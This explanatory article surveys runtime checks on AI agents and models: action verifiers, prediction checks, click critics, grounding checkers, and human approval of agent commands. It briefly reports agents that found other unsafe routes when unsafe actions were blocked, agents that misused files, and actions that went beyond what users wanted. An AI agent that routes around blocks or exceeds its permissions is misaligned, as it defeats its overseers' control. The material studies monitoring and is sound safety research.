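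With three of the four language models tested, BLACKSWAN cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as the agent without a check, and completed 1.4 to 2.25 times as many tasks. With the fourth model, it raised the completion rate from 77.5% to 83.5%. When the cost is near the top of the 1.5 to 9.4 range, it makes sense to reserve the method for actions that are hard to undo.

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't always lead to good results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for verifying agents, describes an experiment that blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey notes that this is a single, unreplicated result. BLACKSWAN's results may differ because it gives the agent the evidence against its action, which helps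 the agent correct the action instead of looking for a way around the block.

A model can also only find evidence that the system makes available. Suppose an agent sends a payment and gets no reply. If success and failure look the same to the agent, more reasoning can't tell it whether the payment went through. Wang recommends changing the tool, either by adding a way to look up the payment's status or by making it safe to send the request again. The server could, for example, ignore a second payment with the same ID. In tests with three families of models, tools that explicitly handled such side effects reduced duplicate actions by 57 percentage points.

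### Comparing the result with a prediction

Predictions can also show when an agent's understanding of the situation has become outdated partway through a task. Many agents choose one action at a time and look at the result before choosing the next, which is slow and uses a lot of computation. Planning several actions at once uses less, but the later actions may be based on a situation that no longer exists.

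Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, let the agent plan up to five actions at once and write down the expected result of each. After each action, a separate step compares the expectation with what the agent observes. If they match, the next action runs; otherwise, the system throws away the rest of the plan and the agent makes a new one. In one example, a robot plans to pick up a pear and carry it to the sofa. The image after the first action shows no pear, so the robot stops instead of going to the sofa with an empty gripper.

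For text, a small model turns both descriptions into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. For images, a language model that can read pictures makes the comparison. Actions that only gather information don't need a prediction, because their purpose is to find out something unknown.

| Average score (0 to 100) | One action at a time | Batches, no check | Batches with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
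| Household tasks in text | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 |
| Science tasks in text | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 |
| Household tasks with images | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 |
| Token use, relative to one at a time | 1 | 0.38–0.57 | 0.65–0.71 |

With the check, an agent that plans its actions in batches performs nearly as well as one that looks again after every action, and it uses 29% to 35% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which largely determine the price). This makes it one of the few checks worth running even when mistakes do little harm.

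To test the comparison itself, two graduate students labelled 300 pairs of predictions and observations for each environment. The method's precision and recall were both at least 96% in the text environments, but 89% and 87% with images.

Like read-back, the comparison cannot stop the action that has just run, but it works as a check on the remaining actions in the batch before they run.

### Agents that keep an old belief

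A failed prediction helps only if the agent revises its beliefs in response. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household agent that needs a knife. Its latest observation mentions a knife on the table, but the agent reasons that it still has to find one and searches elsewhere.

To find out what the agent believes, the researchers add a yes-or-no question to the record of the task, such as whether there is a knife on the table. They read the scores that the model gives to the answers "yes" and "no" and compute

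belief = (*yes* − *no*, with the record) − (*yes* − *no*, without the record)

The second part removes any preference that comes from the wording of the question. Suppose "no" scores 3 points higher than "yes" with the record and 1 point higher without it. The belief is −3 − (−1) = −2, so the record has pushed the model towards "no", and that belief is wrong if there is a knife on the table.

They measured this in 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an important observation. Before acting, the agents had no strong belief either way. After acting, but before seeing the result, they had a strong and wrong belief about what it would be. Seeing the result moved that belief slightly in the right direction, but not enough to correct it. The researchers call this belief inertia. The museum robot's entropy filter caused a similar problem by discarding readings that didn't fit the robot's assumed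 position, but nobody programmed these agents to discard anything.

The researchers picked cases in which the agent had ignored something, so the measurements show what happens in such cases but not how common they are. In a second experiment, which is more informative about the cause, they added a plain description of the true situation to the record. The agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more of the tasks, so they could use the information once someone had stated it clearly.

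The proposed remedy is to have the agent write down, before each action, what it expected to observe, whether the observation agrees, and an updated summary of the situation. With DeepSeek V3.2 and an ordinary step-by-step agent, this raised success rates by 0.7 to 3.1 points across three simulated environments. Two small models that the researchers trained to use the method gained about 10 points on average. These models have 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most current agents, so the larger gain may not carry over.

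The method can also reduce token use, because the short summary replaces the full record of the task. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 1,213 to 893 tokens per task. When DeepSeek V3.2 was simply told to reflect several times, it used more reasoning tokens than with the three-part method and succeeded less often (46.3% compared with 49.8%), so the benefit doesn't come just from thinking longer.

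The method is weaker than it could be because, according to the paper's formulas, the model already has the new observation in its input when it writes what it expected, so it may adjust its "prediction" to fit. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by having the agent write its predictions before anything runs and leaving the comparison to a separate step. That step can stop the plan even if the agent would not have noticed the mismatch.

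### A screenshot of the wrong size

Some agents operate a computer by receiving a screenshot and replying with the coordinates of the next click. Those coordinates refer to the image the model received, which may not be the same size as the screen.

In *WebFovea*, Han (2026) describes running into this problem while building a web agent for a competition. The browser window measured 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but the service that ran the model shrank each screenshot to about 1,440 by 810 before the model received it. A button 1,200 pixels from the left edge of the window and 800 from the top would appear at (900, 600) in the smaller image, and the model would correctly give that position. The program that controls the browser would then treat those coordinates as a position in the full-sized window and click about 360 pixels away from the button, 300 too far left and 200 too high.

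If a scaling error puts every click at three-quarters of its intended coordinates, each click is off by a quarter of the target's distance from the top left corner of the screen. A click meant for a button at (80, 40) lands at (60, 30), which may well still be on the button. The agent therefore succeeds near that corner and fails elsewhere, which looks more like poor reasoning than a wrong scale.

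None of the 1,312 recorded clicks was further right than 1,440 pixels or further down than 810, which suggested the cause. Han then confirmed it with a test image containing six markers at known positions. The markers have to be spread out because a single one near the top left corner would hardly reveal the error.

The solution was to shrink the screenshots before sending them, to a size that the service would not resize, and to scale the model's answers back up. On one page, the agent then clicked within 5 pixels of three targets that it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. The number of tasks it completed rose from 8 to 20 out of 24. The new version also contained other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to this one, because misplaced clicks had kept the agent repeating itself until it ran out of steps.

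*GUI-Primitives* (2026), a study of how well models locate things on a screen, found this problem in all three commercial services it tested. In one case, GPT-5 gave the coordinates (662, 541) for a target near (1,940, 1,600) on a screen 3,840 pixels wide. Multiplying both numbers by 2.95 puts the click on the target. In a test with high-resolution screens, about 1,500 of GPT-5's 1,581 answers needed rescaling, as did 1,297 of Claude Sonnet's. Without that correction, a benchmark counts conversion errors as the model's mistakes.

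A program can also check afterwards whether a click did anything. Han's agent compares the page before and after each action, and notifies the model if nothing has changed. At first it checked only the main page and missed smaller pages embedded in it, such as charts. When a click on one of these worked, the model received a note that there was no detectable change and abandoned the action. Correcting the notes did not by itself change the model's behaviour, so Han added fixed limits on some actions, which the program enforces regardless of the model's output.

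### The screen changes before the click

Even with the right scale, a click can miss because the screen has changed since the screenshot. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds between the screenshot and the action on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. In that time a page can finish loading and push a button down, or a dialog box can cover it.

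Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four ways in which this goes wrong:

- The agent never sees the relevant change, because it appears and disappears between two screenshots.
- A newer screenshot is available, but the agent still acts on the old one.
- The click is right when the agent commits to it and wrong by the time it arrives.
- The click arrives after the opportunity has passed.

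A faster model would help with all of these, but it isn't always necessary. In one of Chen and Wang's tests, the agent must click a balloon drifting across the screen. At 16 pixels per second, the balloon moves about 100 pixels in 6.5 seconds, so a click on its old position misses. When the system moved the pending click to the balloon's latest position just before sending it, success rose from 0% to 100%, even though the model answered no faster. With a smaller model, it rose from 0% to only 69%. The method suits cases where the agent's intention is still right and only the position has changed. If a "Buy" button has turned into a "Sell" button, the agent has to decide again.

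NightWatch, a system by Su and colleagues, cancels the click instead. A small model monitors the screen while the large one works out the next action. Before each click, the small model checks whether the target is still there and uncovered. If not, the agent restarts the step with a fresh screenshot. In a colour-matching game, the agent chose the cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, so NightWatch cancelled a click that would have hit the orange one. NightWatch can also interrupt the agent's reasoning when an error or dialog box appears, and resume the agent as soon as a page has finished loading.

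The researchers compared an agent that has a watcher with one that doesn't, and with PUSV, an earlier method that compares the pixels around the target just before each click. They count an action as stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but not on the screen showing when the action took effect.

| | No watcher | Pixel check | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale actions, desktop tasks | 17.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% |
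| Tasks completed, desktop | 66.3% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Tasks completed, changing web pages | 39.5% | 33.3% | 44.2% |

Halving the stale actions on the desktop made no clear difference to the number of completed tasks, so most stale clicks there are probably harmless or easy to repeat. Most of the reduction in stale actions must have come from better-timed screenshots, because NightWatch cancelled only about three clicks per 100 desktop tasks.

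On web pages that keep changing, NightWatch cancelled clicks in about 6% of steps. Without these cancellations, the share of clicks whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. The gain of 4.7 points in completed tasks is less certain than the drop in these clicks, because it is only about as large as the variation between runs.

The pixel check did worse than no check on these pages because of false alarms. A live dashboard refreshes all the time, and a comparison of pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. Every false alarm makes the agent reconsider while the page keeps changing.

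NightWatch needs an extra graphics processor and takes about a quarter of a second to check a click. It still shortened the average desktop task by 8%, because the agent spent less time waiting for pages that had already loaded. But the screen can change again during or after the check. If it changes faster than the agent can choose a click, starting again never produces a valid one.

### Critics that judge a click

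A more general check uses a second model to judge from the screenshot whether a proposed click makes sense. Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a model, GUI-Critic-R1, and their paper has the same main title as Althoubi's, *Look Before You Leap*. The model gives the agent feedback before the action runs, which matters most for steps such as payments and deletions.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) independently tested GUI-Critic-R1 in *OS-Oracle*, using 738 proposed actions on phones, websites and desktops that people had labeled right or wrong. GUI-Critic-R1 judged only 59.5% correctly, where flipping a coin would give 50%. The general-purpose model it was built from judged 58.3% correctly without any training as a critic. With 738 cases, a difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance. GUI-Critic-R1 was trained only on phone data, but that doesn't explain the result, because the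 gap was just as small on the phone tasks.

Wu and colleagues' critic, trained on 310,000 examples from all three platforms, scored 68.0%, about the same as GPT-5 at 68.2%. They had it review a small agent's clicks on OSWorld, and the agent had up to three attempts to replace a rejected action. The agent's success rate rose from 29.2% to 31.0%. With GPT-4o as the critic, performance tended to fall because its wrong objections led the agent into mistakes. A weak agent may also be unable to make much use of a correct objection.

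*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports that its newer critic of proposed steps agreed with human experts on 88.7% of 200 sampled steps. Although this looks better than the earlier critic's figure, the two aren't comparable because the steps came from different sources and one set may have been easier. We can also infer little from the agreement rate about the balance between misses and false alarms. If 85% of the steps were good, for example, a critic that approved everything would agree with the experts 85% of the time.

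One difficulty in training critics is finding realistic mistakes. *GAIA* (2026) notes that earlier critics often trained on artificial errors, such as clicks at random locations, which don't resemble what agents really do. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also uses artificial errors, but models them on 12 types of mistake that agents make, including missing the right button and typing before selecting a text field.

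Training the critic better won't help with every frame mismatch. If a critic receives the same shrunken screenshot as Han's agent, a click at (900, 600) falls exactly on the button in that image, so the critic approves it. The error arises afterwards, when the browser program converts the coordinates, and only a check of the actual click position can catch it. *GAIA* also notes that critics cause delays when they reason at length before answering. If a critic takes three seconds to check a click on a live screen, the button may move in that time.

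## Checking a language model's claims against its sources

A language model can do harm without running a command. If it summarizes a medical record and recommends a dose, a nurse may give that dose. The model's text therefore needs to be checked before anyone acts on it, usually by comparing it with its source documents.

Checking a model's claims against its sources tests grounding, the link between what the model writes and the document it refers to. Grounding still fails often. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 table from the company Vectara showing how often models add unsupported content when they summarize a document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Newer models weren't reliably better. For example, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, while the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 7.0%.

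### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a model summarizes a medical study as "The trial enrolled 240 adults and halved the relapse rate." The study did enroll 240 adults, but relapses fell from 30% to 21%. A typical checker works like this:

1. A model splits the answer into single claims. Here there are two, one about the 240 adults and one about the relapse rate.
2. A search finds the passage that each claim rests on.
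3. A second model judges whether the passage supports the claim. It should accept the first claim and reject the second, because half of 30% is 15%.
4. A program combines the verdicts into one score.

Averaging the scores of individual claims can hide a serious error. The checking prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing how well models answer questions about company documents, gives one point for each supported claim and half a point for each partly supported one, then divides the total by the number of claims. An answer with nine supported claims and one wrong dose scores 0.9. When an error could be dangerous, giving the whole answer the score of its weakest claim is safer.

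*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the weakest-claim rule to check the comments that reviewers write about scientific papers. These comments are hard to split into claims because they often imply a claim without stating it. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" implies that they didn't. GPT-5.5, a large model, therefore rewrites each comment as explicit statements without reading the paper. Jev, a much cheaper model, then checks each statement against the paper.

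On reviews of language-processing papers, Jev scored 49.9 when it judged whole comments, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Splitting the comments into rewritten statements raised its score to 63.1. GPT-5.5 scored 63.2 when it read the paper and judged the comments itself, but this cost four times as much. Both methods still scored closer to guessing than to perfect.

### Cheap checkers and large judges

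Small checkers have been competitive with much larger models for a while. MiniCheck (2024) is a small model trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a test on about 3,000 claims in which MiniCheck was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the far larger GPT-4o.

In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared one of them, Jev, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document.

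| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over the collections | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Misses (unsupported claims accepted) | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| False alarms (supported claims rejected) | 18.2% | 26.6% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

As with the robot monitors, balanced accuracy gives equal weight to both kinds of case, which here are supported and unsupported claims. The false alarm rates are calculated from the study's other counts. Both error rates pool all 495 claims, so they don't match the first row exactly.

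The two models score almost the same on the measure researchers usually report, even though one costs 187 times as much as the other. But Jev accepts considerably more unsupported claims, which matters if the claim is a dose. Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern in a sample of 2,992 claims. Two cheap decision models missed about a third of the unsupported claims and rejected about 11% of the supported ones, while a large general-purpose model got about 20% of each kind wrong.

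False alarms add up over a long answer. If errors on different claims are independent, Jev would check an answer with ten supported claims without raising a false alarm only 13% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra only 5% of the time. Claims in everyday use may be easier to check than those in the benchmark, but a rule that blocks an answer after one alarm would still block many good answers.

Using both models as judges helps only a little. GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 unsupported claims, and Jev also accepted 24 of them. Requiring both to approve a claim would lower misses from 14.1% to 12.1% but raise false alarms from 26.6% to 30.6%.

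Letting Jev abstain when its confidence is low helps more. On the 35% of claims where its probabilities showed the most confidence, Jev missed only 2.1% of the unsupported ones, but a person or another system has to check the remaining 65%. Do Rosario and Atef simulated passing the claims on which Jev was less confident to GPT-6 Astra. This cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims and was about as accurate as using GPT-6 Astra for every claim, but it missed 19.2% of the unsupported claims. Passing the same number of randomly chosen claims to GPT-6 Astra gave about the same accuracy.

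### How good are the best scores?

The best result on the full LLM-AggreFact test of 29,320 claims is 79.5%, from a system that Hobbs and Hinson built and sell. The system combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. The best single model matches that result. On average across the collections, the system misses 22.8% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 18.1% of supported ones.

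The system's largest advantage is on summaries of full-length news articles, where it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for one of its cheap models alone. Many of the additional summaries it caught had a single wrong detail, such as a wrong quantity or two sides swapped, which the system found by checking one sentence at a time. A wrong dose in a long medical summary would be the same kind of error. The system still missed 24 unsupported summaries, and the margin is uncertain with only 57 cases.

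Google's FACTS benchmarks test the models that write the answers. In the grounding part, a model answers a request using a document of up to about 32,000 tokens. The answer counts as accurate only if it addresses the request and all its claims are grounded, so a model can't score well with vague answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports a top grounding score of 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%.

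The judges in this benchmark are language models too, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues compared their verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. The published rates imply that 68 of these were ungrounded, and that Gemini accepted 35 of the 68 and GPT-5 accepted 22. Gemini also rejected 17% of the grounded answers, and GPT-5 rejected 27%. If the judges were equally strict with every model, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%. The top score may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks, and a gap of a few points between two models is hard to interpret.

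### The right dose for somebody else

Even a perfect checker would miss the error when a system retrieves the wrong patient's record. Suppose two patients in a hospital are called Anna Berg. A doctor requests a dose of a blood thinner for one of them, and the system retrieves the other's record. The hospital's protocol is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight twice a day, or once a day for patients with severely reduced kidney function.

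| Claim in the answer | Source | Verdict | True for the patient in the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg weighs 82 kg | Nurse's note | Supported | 54 kg |
| Her kidneys work normally | Lab report | Supported | Severely reduced function |
| The protocol for her is 1 mg/kg twice a day | Hospital protocol | Supported | 1 mg/kg once a day |
| She should get 82 mg twice a day | The three claims above | Supported | 54 mg once a day |

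The patient would get 164 mg a day instead of 54 mg, about three times the right amount. The checker tests only whether the record supports each claim, and all its verdicts on that are correct. It doesn't check whose record it is. The answer agrees with data that share its error, just as a surgical registration can fit the markers perfectly in the wrong position. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all read the same record.

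Hospitals had this problem before they used language models. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as a patient scheduled for surgery. In another case, a team let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened someone else's record, which contained a do-not-resuscitate order.

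Retrieval can also mix up patients even when nobody has opened the wrong record. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) tested a model that writes chest X-ray reports using similar patients' reports as examples. Even when the examples were relevant, 95% of the new reports contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in an example but not in the correct report. Some of the copied text described another patient's implanted devices or past operations. A checker that used the retrieved examples as its source would find support for every copied mention of a device.

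The same thing happens when a rule has changed. For four decades, US courts deferred to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. A legal memo from 2020 fully supports the claim that courts must defer, so the claim passes the check even though it is now wrong.

Outdated documents easily mislead models, even on questions the models answer correctly without them. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without any document, but got 74 of those wrong after it received one outdated document.

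### Whose record, which version, which place?

These errors call for a check on the source's identity before anyone checks the claims:

| Question | Compare | With |
|---|---|---|
| Whose record is it? | Patient number in the record | Number on the patient's wristband |
| Which version is it? | Version of the document | Version that the user asked about or has installed |
| When does it apply? | First and last day on which it is valid | Day on which someone will act on it |
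| Where does it apply? | Country, city or hospital it covers | Place where someone will act on it |

It is easy to forget to check whether a source applies to the situation at hand. The claim that drivers may turn right at a red light can match a current California traffic rule and still be wrong in New York City.

A program can make each of these comparisons almost instantly without a language model, provided that the documents contain the information. Search systems often split documents into short pieces, so the patient number at the top of a page may be separated from the weight. The system therefore needs to store the patient number with every piece.

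The value used to check a model's answer must come from outside that answer. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI products that write notes from recorded medical consultations and have no access to patient records. In 34 consultations, they invented details of the patient's identity. A program that took the patient's age from such a note and looked for a matching record could confirm the wrong person.

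The request can also be wrong. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, one doctor described clicking on a patient's name and later realizing that the previous patient's record was still open. If the system takes the patient number from the open record, checking the number against that record will produce a match even when it is the wrong patient's. A wristband is better evidence because it is attached to the patient. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which tubes containing another patient's blood were more than three times as common at facilities with manual identity checks as at those with electronic ones. But staff can scan a copy of the wristband away from the bed, and that scan doesn't confirm who is in the bed.

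Keeping other patients' data out of the search is safer. *MedBeads* (2026), a design for medical records that AI systems can search, blocks a retrieval if a link leads outside the requested patient's data. The current version doesn't yet enforce this separation everywhere, and *MedBeads* presents complete protection as a goal that still has to be tested.

*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps to filter sources by version. One of its questions was about a setting called `bias` in a component of the programming library PyTorch 2.0. That version doesn't have the setting, but later ones do, and an ordinary search ranked the pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 above the page for 2.0. Across tests on software documentation and UK legislation, organizing documents by version and searching only the requested one raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points.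 In one comparison, accuracy was 85.5% with a plain version filter and 86.1% with a more elaborate index that links the versions.

The filter doesn't work for questions such as when a feature was added, because answering them requires comparing two versions. A date can't replace a version number, since two versions can come out on the same day, as Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 did.

### Models that assume the wrong year

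The current date is one frame of reference, and a model without a clock has to guess it. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the model rejected his statement that it was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only after it got access to current information.

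The problem also appeared in ordinary work. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. The model had the correct date but dismissed it as part of a fictional story. A summary of its reasoning called the text "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

A check of whether a source supports a claim can miss a wrong year if the model doing the checking assumes the same year. Suppose a patient was born in June 1961 and a model in December 2026 assumes it is still 2024. The model calculates an age of 63 instead of 65, which matters if the dose changes at 65. The birth date in the record is correct, and a second model with the same assumption will accept the calculation.

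van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the assumed year in two ways. They asked models for the year directly, and they had them continue phrases such as "In 2023 there", where "was" treats the year as past and "will" treats it as future. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data.

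The researchers then put a different year in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. When asked the year, a small model trained to use this information answered correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched the target year for only 1.7%. Larger models had the same problem to varying degrees. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the right year, but its tenses matched that year for only 53.3% of the targets.

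The study's target years ran from 1900 to 2250, a much harder test than moving a model's assumed date forward by a year or two. The study doesn't measure how often a wrong tense leads to a wrong answer. Still, a model that states the correct date when asked may not use it everywhere else.

Telling a model the current date doesn't reliably make it reject an outdated document. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the advice changed and one after. The date alone made little difference. If the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

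It therefore makes sense to have a program take the date from a clock, calculate ages and remove expired documents before the model reads anything. The model still needs the date to word its answers, and in a long session it needs the date more than once. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents' decisions about when to use a tool often don't fit the time that has passed. For example, a blood test result that was current when the conversation began may be out of date by the time someone asks for the next dose.

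## How people come to follow, ignore or wave through checks

Many checks end with a message to a person, such as a terrain warning, a rejected claim or a request to approve a command. Whether the check prevents anything then depends on how the person responds, and earlier messages affect that response. Psychologists have studied this for decades in pilots and students who watch gauges. Researchers have recently begun to study it in people who supervise coding agents.

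### Two ways to trust an alarm

In 2004 Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (relaxing while it is silent). A pilot who climbs on hearing "pull up" is complying, and a pilot who stops looking out for mountains because no warning has sounded is relying.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), summarize Meyer's argument that compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. False alarms mainly lower the first share, so they should make people slower to respond to alarms. Misses mainly lower the second, so they should make people monitor the raw data.

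Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called depending on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting automation that would help "disuse". Lee and See (2004) argued that designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can do. Meyer's distinction shows why a single level of trust isn't enough. In the first example, with 10,000 actions, most alarms are false but nearly every silence is correct, so a sensible user would doubt each alarm and still trust the silence.

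### What false alarms and misses do to people

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the distinction with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. Each of the other groups had a spoken alarm that either was perfect, gave many false alarms (32 false and 40 true), or missed many failures (32 missed and 8 caught). The students knew which type of error to expect.

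| Alarm | True alarms followed | False alarms followed | Correct silences accepted | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 96% | – | 93% | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 100% | – | 82% | 2.61 |

The detection score, *d*′, measures how well the students told failures from normal readings, and guessing gives a score of 0. The students scored lower with an alarm that often went off falsely than with no alarm.

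Misses had the effect that Meyer's argument predicts. Students with the miss-prone alarm followed it every time it sounded, but they didn't trust its silence. False alarms did more damage than predicted. The alarm that gave them never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even while it was silent, their joystick errors were much larger than with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights in an earlier study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, and also found that false alarms drew attention to the raw data.

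The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only seven or eight students. Each imperfect alarm made only one type of error, which is unusual, so Wiczorek and colleagues tested cues that made both types. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after a red or green cue indicated whether it was there. Changing the accuracy of the green cues from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on how far the students followed the red ones. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, the students gave the green ones no weight, even though 90% of those were right.

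The students saw a cue in every aided trial and learned immediately whether they had been right, so the explanation that false alarms are easier to notice than misses doesn't fit this experiment well. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of reacting for nothing, so any error makes them less willing to relax. They also cite a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of true alarms. Misses can therefore do more harm than false alarms in some settings. Across these experiments, errors reduced reliance more easily than compliance.

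### Acting on as many alarms as have proved true

People often act on some uncertain alarms and ignore others. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter. The rest responded to nearly all or nearly none.

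Probability matching, or acting on alarms about as often as they are true, works badly if the person can't tell which alarms are true, though it seems like a fair compromise. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who acts on every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who acts on a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Acting on a random share of alarms, equal to the share that are real, works even worse when true alarms are rare. In the first example, 4.6% of the alarms are real, so a person who acts on a random 4.6% of them will stop only about two of the 50 mismatches. Acting on every alarm is better if a mismatch would do serious harm, and switching the check off is better if a mismatch would be trivial.

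Looking into an alarm helps people judge whether to follow it. The students in Dixon's experiment followed 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones, so they must have used the gauge to tell them apart. But looking takes time, and people may put it off when alarms are usually wrong. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people responded more slowly when fewer warnings were true. Airline crews who discount terrain warnings after GPS spoofing have also learned from false warnings, but they have much less time to look.

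### Users approve 97% of an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

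A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. To measure how well people review, researchers need to test them with requests known to be dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside vendor to work on a coding task in a test environment. At some point during the task, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a language model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

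The testers added almost nothing to the classifier. It let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The test may underestimate careful users because the testers had no project of their own to lose. Developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own database. In the X-ray experiments, however, people who felt more was at stake looked more often but did not clearly become more accurate. The decline over a session is also less certain than the overall rate, because the announcement doesn't explain how the timing of the dangerous command was chosen.

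The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's March test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, and it stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, but its own experiment suggests they would have to review them very differently from how the testers answered permission requests.

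Reading an approval request carefully may not be enough, because some requests contain too little information. Zhong and colleagues found that user review played a part in 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in that file, but the prompt doesn't show the code.

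### Careless habit or a different way of supervising?

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose with experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%.

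Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, given that 69.2% of the software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said they interrupt or redirect agents. Users of Claude Code also reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans may get more attention because they are about what the user wants, although some of those rejections are probably requests for improvements unrelated to safety.

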